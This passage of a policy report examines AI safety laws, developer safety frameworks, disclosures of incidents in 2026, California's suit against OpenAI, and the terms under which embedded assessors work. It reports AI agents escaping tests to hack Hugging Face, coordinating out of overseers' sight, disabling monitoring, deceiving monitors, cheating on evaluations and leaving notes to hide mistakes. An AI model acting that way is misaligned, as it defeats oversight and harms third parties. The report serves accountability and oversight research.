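Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so the strength of SB 53 depends partly on how much developers promise in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

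Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks largely lacked mechanisms for independent oversight. Seven scored zero even for involving internal auditors, who would be the developer's own employees. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider can hardly prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less.

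The study scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. But outsiders can at least look for breaches of a specific promise. In a framework published under SB 53 in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, then searched the system cards for three releases, the latest of which was GPT-6 Astra, found no tiers, and accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

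OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied in effect that assessments under the older policy do not cover loss of control. Forlini reports no ruling on the dispute. The Midas Project could raise the issue without seeing anything confidential, because the framework listed what the system cards should have contained. It still could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers and left them out or had never assigned them.

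### Rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate the people who check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says such an organization may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its findings.

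*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The assessments are voluntary for developers. If somebody sues a developer over harm, a court may consider an audit, though not as conclusive evidence, which gives developers some reason to commission audits. The developer still chooses and pays the assessor, as factories did under the old rules in Gujarat.

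AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, which could keep readers from mistaking a narrow audit for a thorough one. However, the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the company, which could publish a good report and keep a bad one private. Outsiders might then never learn that the audit took place.

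Auditors may not assess their own work, and anyone who worked for the company on the matter being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. The enacted bill bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, although it first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest its removal.

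### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess the developers. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report, and up to $3 million for later ones.

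KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. California's two audit laws let developers choose never to be checked, but a compulsory audit removes that choice. Requiring an audit does not by itself settle who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may see. In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with third parties verifying compliance.

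The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The Code also calls for outside evaluations of many models. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, with the two-day deadline applying to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

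Besides reading these documents, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A developer can therefore be fined for leaving something out, even if every statement in its answer is true. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million. If the Commission imposed the full amount, a 1.7 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter that developer from hiding a result to gain $10 million.

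An authority also needs staff who can tell whether a document is misleading. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines disclosures about the data used to train models, argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints about these disclosures. It advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can currently verify unless they also set up a way to check them.

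### How many claims a reader can check

Legal powers matter less when developers publish enough for anyone to test what they say. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. The study rated each claim's reproducibility on a six-field rubric. Only 21 per cent of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

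The study identified three main reasons for failure: ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test, and lack of access to what the testers used. For example, a developer might write in a system card that a model "reliably refuses" to help with weapons. "Reliably" could mean nine times out of ten or 999 times out of 1,000. The card may also omit how many requests the testers tried or who judged the answers. Even with those details, nobody can repeat the test without the requests themselves, and publishing them might help people who want to build weapons. A developer could easily fix the wording and describe the test. Providing access publicly is harder, but a developer could give the requests to an assessor in confidence.

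Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Even if they were a random selection, the true share of verifiable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 33 per cent. Claims from the same document probably resemble one another, which makes the estimate even less certain. A different rubric might also give a different figure. The 79 per cent of claims that were not verifiable are not necessarily false, since a developer can describe an honest test badly. The study did not test completeness.

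Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed a larger set of 412 claims, drawn from 68 model cards (documents similar to system cards) on the Hugging Face platform and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University project that evaluates models. It rated 38.1 per cent of the claims as well supported, 20.1 per cent as unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Among claims about safety, 26.3 per cent were well supported and 28.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. The two studies' headline figures are not directly comparable, because a claim can have good evidence even if readers cannot repeat the test, and because HELM's reports are not self-reports by developers. But in both studies, most claims fell short of the study's highest standard.

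### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which acknowledged this order of events. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

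Other incidents came to light differently. The table compares the Hugging Face attack with one in which OpenAI models entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and with three break-ins by Anthropic's models that Anadolu Agency reported in July.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
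| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI, in September |
| Three organisations entered during Anthropic's evaluations | From April onwards | By 30 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |

Hugging Face could tell the public what had happened to its systems, but only OpenAI had the records needed to identify which models were responsible. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its agents' involvement. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to learn of the entry and then about another month to give notice. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay, but a legal deadline could shorten the second.

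Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing break-ins that might otherwise have stayed unknown. It announced them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having searched its records because of the Hugging Face attack, but does not prove it.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. An incident that kills or injures nobody and does no more than $1 billion of damage counts only if a model deceived its developer to evade its controls, the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) had said that the law created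 a way to report "potential critical safety incidents", but developers are required to report only actual ones.

A lower threshold would not have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and would have had 15 days to report it, until 4 August, which is two weeks after it told the public. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its agents poorly also has longer to report. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Such a rule could address the problem if someone checked whether the monitoring worked.

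### California's case against OpenAI

State officials also asked OpenAI for information directly. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack. California served the company with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November.

California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's general unfair competition law and on public nuisance law. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged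 misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what the company's models had done, which included publishing technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

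Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Those incidents are the losses of control that OpenAI reported, and the state has not shown that each was a cyberattack. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

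Other developers may conclude that candour is risky, since a company that kept no records would have given the state less to quote. The state can reasonably answer that admitting a danger does not excuse creating it. Kaplow and Shavell's discount for confessing would be a compromise, but SB 53 offers no such discount and says only that the penalty should depend on the severity of the violation.

### What a count of incidents cannot show

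From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Neither that summary nor OpenAI's figure of more than 80 can reveal how many incidents went unreported. The number disclosed depends on how many occurred, what share the developer noticed and what share of those it disclosed:

disclosed = occurred × share noticed × share of those disclosed

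A developer that reports 80 incidents may have had 100, noticed 80 and disclosed them all, or it may have had 800, noticed 160 and disclosed half. Reported counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies. A developer that reports 80 of its 100 incidents looks worse than one that reports 15 of 300, although the second had more incidents and missed or hid nearly all of them.

A second list, compiled independently of the developer, would help outsiders estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose outside organisations detect 20 break-ins, and 10 of these are among the 80 incidents the developer disclosed. The developer has then disclosed half of the incidents on the outsiders' list. If it disclosed the same share of all incidents, there were about 160 in total. That estimate is probably too low, because both the outside organisations and the developer are more likely to notice a dramatic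 attack than a quiet one.

Victims also cannot report an incident that never leaves the developer's own computers. The California complaint alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which no outsider would have seen. If agents can disable monitoring, the developer may have no record of the incident either. An assessor would have to stage harmless incidents, much like the deliberately disconnected alarm, to estimate how many real ones a developer misses.

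## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

When an incident stays on a developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access to its staff, systems or records, might still find it. Embedding is new. For most of the time since 2023, outside evaluators instead tested nearly finished models shortly before release, and the developer made the final decision on what they could publish.

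### Testing models on the developer's terms

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, when it was still part of another nonprofit. It later said that nobody should think it had audited either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR wanted to correct the mistaken belief that it officially oversaw the leading developers and would warn the public about anything alarming.

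METR had better access by June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model and a version without guardrails, let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it excluded those attempts. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement, whereas a developer writing its own system card could have truthfully quoted any one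 of them alone.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI may never have wanted to use that right, but if it had blocked a post entirely, there would have been no post to tell readers about it.

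Assessors have sometimes been blunt under such agreements. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, an internal critique by its own staff, and interviews with key employees. METR thought the review went well but that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Reviewing a later Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. An assessor can find faults like these by reading the developer's argument closely, but it needs access to much more of the company to find out what the developer has left out.

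### One report on four companies

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 covered the companies' internal use of AI, whether or not they were about to release a model. It had four stages:

- Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents.
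- METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
- Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Until it had approved some, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.
- METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but METR did not need their approval.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make one very hard to stop. It published this conclusion on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and expected the agents to become more capable within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Even a good assessment describes a company as it was some time ago, and in this industry a delay of a few months can matter.

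The last stage was a gain for METR, because companies could previously stop it from publishing some reports. METR was also unusually frank about how it had held back. It contested few redactions and mentioned one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

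Dropping a weak claim is normally good practice, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may demand stronger evidence for an unflattering claim than for a flattering one, perhaps without noticing. Assessors who avoid comparisons may also miss problems. Comparing banks' estimates for the same loans exposed understated risks, and comparing four companies' monitoring systems might be just as revealing.

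In the same period, METR red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, meaning it deliberately tried to get past them. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately. Such red-teaming is one way to estimate how many incidents a developer fails to notice.

### Reading the records of an attack

After the Hugging Face attack, METR studied OpenAI's records of its agents' actions and published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's *Featured Research* page describes the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI and says that METR takes no payment for such work. Hugging Face could not have supplied this evidence, since its logs recorded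 only what the agents did to its systems.

A person would need about 29 working weeks to read those 70,000 items at one minute each. Investigators of an incident this large therefore have to rely on software, usually another AI model, to select much of what they read.

A company searching its own records can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for similar incidents and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in there. METR's investigation had therefore made Anthropic's account more complete before METR reported anything. Anthropic might have found the missing set eventually, but preparing the files for an outsider gave its staff a reason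 to check them.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although one Claude model was judging the conduct of others. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and they would have missed the worst one. The model had written in its reasoning that it was attacking a simulation, and the monitor accepted that claim as true.

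An assessor could read a random sample of the transcripts by hand, but this reveals little if incidents are rare. If she read 300 of the 9.2 million and found nothing, she could be fairly confident only that fewer than 1 per cent contained an incident, and 1 per cent is 92,000 transcripts. She would learn more by slipping in a few hundred transcripts of staged attacks and seeing how many Claude flagged.

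Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has already changed its own explanation once. In July it suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that it had trusted the models' stated reasons too much, and that the models had interpreted strong evidence that the targets were real in whatever way let them continue.

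### What unreleased models added

In a separate project, METR reported in November on the pace of research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR used Anthropic's own index of test scores and got 1.9. Infobae reported that METR's figure was higher because METR had included models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. An outsider could have checked every public model's scores without learning that these three existed.

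Access to staff was less useful on this question. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because one person's faster coding does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as it received more detailed information over the eleven weeks, and it ended without much confidence in its answer. An assessor with half the time might have stopped at an earlier answer and been more confident in it.

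METR could publish its overall conclusions, but not the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR included a table of the main pieces of evidence and marked which ones it could discuss. This let readers see where the gaps were. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that one gap was the analysis of bottlenecks. So the public has METR's opinion that nothing is likely to slow Anthropic much within a year, but not the reasoning another expert would need to dispute it.

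### The terms of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that under the accord it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Such assessments can be much narrower than employee-like access, so OpenAI could keep this commitment without accepting embedded assessors.

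Anthropic described its arrangements in October, and CNA reported that it has three tiers of access. First-tier assessors investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier assessors see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the assessors may challenge them in public. Third-tier assessors have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. METR was the only assessor in the third tier.

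OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that makes tools for examining what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Staff interviews | Internal messages | Payment | Redaction and publication |
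|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | – | – | – | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | Wider than the first tier | – | – | – | – | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | – | – | – | None | No approval needed; Anthropic can make narrowly defined redactions |
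| Anthropic, incident investigation (METR) | Four break-ins by Claude models | Eight weeks, extendable | Yes, including confidential matters | – | None | – |
| OpenAI (Apollo) | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months | Approved staff only | No Slack | – | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI (METR) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | None listed | No Slack | None | – |
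| OpenAI (Transluce) | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Selected researchers | No Slack | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI (Goodfire) | Monitoring models during training | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers | No Slack | – | Findings go mainly to OpenAI; some publication later |

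Slack is the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, and a model could plausibly learn to cheat during it.

OpenAI's four agreements cover different questions. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide mistakes from users. Transluce will examine the tests themselves, because passing a poor test shows very little about a model.

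Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that in its first assessment, METR may choose what to look for and how to test the model. That freedom applies only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

### How the attestation rule works

Apollo may talk to OpenAI's employees but may not simply publish what they say, for example if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for three days in October.

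1. The conversation can go ahead only if the engineer is on a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest names for the list. If someone who is not on it approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.
2. Apollo can look for proof of its own, such as a three-day gap in the monitoring logs. It may not have those logs, because its access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. If it does find the gap, it can report it, though OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details.
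3. If Apollo cannot establish the fact independently, it asks OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal statement by the company that the fact is true.
4. If OpenAI attests to it, Apollo can publish it.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo must leave the information out. It can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. The engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A formal statement also commits the company, unlike a remark over lunch. California can penalise a large developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would take a legal risk by attesting to something false.

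But the rule removes much of the value of talking to employees. An engineer who volunteers bad news gives the assessor information that the company did not choose to supply. Once Apollo needs an attestation, OpenAI again decides whether the public hears the bad news. The request may also reveal who talked, especially if only four people knew about the monitoring gap.

Readers can learn more from a refusal if OpenAI rarely refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose one request in five concerns something damaging, and OpenAI refuses 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Two-thirds of its refusals would then conceal something damaging. Readers could reasonably be suspicious, provided Apollo can tell them what it asked about. If Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined three attestations, readers would not know whether these concerned its monitoring or something trivial, such as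 its office plans.

### Whether OpenAI can veto a report

In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic has since said that it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. Anthropic can still stop a first-tier assessor from publishing anything.

In June, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but its newer terms with Apollo don't give it that power. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's statement of the terms, which leave Apollo free to reach and publish its own conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI therefore still has a good deal of control over whether anyone else can check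 Apollo's conclusions.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are similar, with one large exception. Transluce controls its own text, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and its staff will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceived its testers and the released models did not, Transluce could publish only the results for the released models.

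OpenAI can veto publication of Transluce's results on internal-only models, which are the models outsiders have the fewest other sources on. The restriction applies to good results as well as bad ones, so it should not make the public findings about released models more flattering, but it leaves the public uninformed about internal-only models. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests OpenAI refused.

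Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so the company will not be able to keep them from its own board. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee. The committee may well be tougher than OpenAI's executives, but it is still part of OpenAI, and Transluce's terms provide no way for an outside body to settle a dispute.

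### The promise of employee-like access

Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable. Because Transluce has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, its statement is strong evidence that the pilots fall short of the promise.

WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Messages that employees sent each other before the assessors arrived would be useful because they weren't written for an assessor to read. An assessor might also find incidents in them that she wouldn't have known to ask about.

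The list of approved employees matters for the same reason. Suppose 600 people at a company work on its models, 12 of them know about a serious problem, and the assessor may interview 30. If she picks the 30 at random, she has about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one person who knows, but if the company picks them, it can reduce that chance to zero. OpenAI may not intend to do this. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and Apollo can nominate candidates. But assessors still need permission, and they can only request people they know to ask for.

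thezvi also noted that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded assessor. METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, and that is not part of the agreed work either.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They argued that the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had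 already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer.

Former employees with a grievance are not neutral witnesses, and outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. But Balesni's account fits the terms that Apollo and Transluce later published. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may affect the pilots. An OpenAI engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration will probably hesitate to tell Apollo anything awkward, whether or not he is on the list.

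OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is plausible, since it and Transluce already intend to carry out a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will include how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI also said that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, which is only partly right. No standard binds developers, but the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the terms it worked under. METR published its own proposal in October, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

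The companies' concerns about secrecy are harder to dismiss. An assessor who can read everything an employee can read could leak a valuable training method, or have it stolen from her laptop. Companies already take that risk with thousands of employees. They screen them, give them secure computers and can sue them if they leak secrets, and they can do much the same with six assessors. Anthropic gives METR's staff company hardware, and OpenAI reviews the people Transluce sends. Secrecy is a better reason to limit what assessors publish than to limit what they see.

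### Who picks the assessor

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own assessors. In Gujarat, a set of reforms that included random assignment made auditors more honest. Assigning assessors to AI companies at random would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise and several of them already work with the companies they would assess.

Goodfire, which is working with OpenAI on AI safety, is an example of an outside assessor whose financial interests could affect its judgment. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire earlier in 2026 for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation that February. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. OpenAI is therefore a possible customer, and perhaps still a possible buyer.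 Anthropic has also owned a small stake in Goodfire since investing $1 million in 2025. These interests need not affect work that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults in their own models, but they would weaken the case for asking the public to trust Goodfire's verdict on OpenAI.

Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as another of its assessors. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Even scrupulous assessors at Faculty could be aware that a harsh report might upset Anthropic, whose partnership is worth far more to Accenture than the assessment. Side contracts seem to have influenced the firms that maintained China's pollution monitors. Nobody has shown anything similar at Faculty, but an overseer would want to know how much business Accenture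 does with Anthropic before relying on Faculty's findings.

METR takes no payment, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from several developers, which it uses in both its research and its evaluations. It also depends on the companies' continued cooperation. No law would prevent a developer that disliked a METR report from declining to take part in the next one.

### What each level of access can reveal

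Researchers have proposed a three-level scale that describes what an assessor may do with a model and what she knows about it. The faults she can detect depend on the level.

| Access level | What the assessor has | What she could find | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | The model's answers and minimal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in ordinary use | Abilities that safeguards hide; reasoning that the model does not show |
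| AL2 (grey box) | Deeper access, such as raw reasoning or a version without safeguards, and substantial information | Hidden abilities; deception that the model writes down | Deception that it does not write down; tests it was prepared for |
| AL3 (white box) | The model's internal workings and comprehensive information, such as how the company trained it | Signs of deception inside the model; training aimed at a particular test | Other models and company decisions outside the scope |

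METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at the second level. The value of the third is easiest to see when a model passes every test of whether it will let people shut it down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research argued that an assessor needs the training data and records to tell whether the company trained the model to do well on that kind of test. If it did, the result is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation the test did not cover.

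The time available limits what an assessor can do at any level. In past evaluations, some outside reviewers had no access before release, some had less than a week, and some had more than 20 working days. An assessor with a few days can run tests she has already prepared, but she needs weeks to notice something odd, design a new test for it and fix the mistakes in that test.

Even an assessor with white-box access to a model may never hear about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which address this by describing how much confidence an audit justifies. At each step up from AAL-1 to AAL-4, the auditor sees more of the organisation, stays longer and takes less on trust.

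At AAL-1, an auditor could catch a badly designed test or a conclusion that does not follow from its evidence. At AAL-2, she examines more of the company's internal information and is more likely to notice contradictions between its documents. At AAL-3 or AAL-4, she would have to allow for the possibility that the company was deceiving her. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

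On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests rate AAL-1 at most. METR's third-tier access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, although Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models. Neither arrangement would reliably expose a company trying to deceive its assessors, and neither METR nor Transluce claims that it would. Assessors working inside a developer's offices would have little chance of discovering a model that the developer had secretly trained on computers they didn't know about.

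## Declarations checked by physical measurement: nuclear safeguards and AI computing

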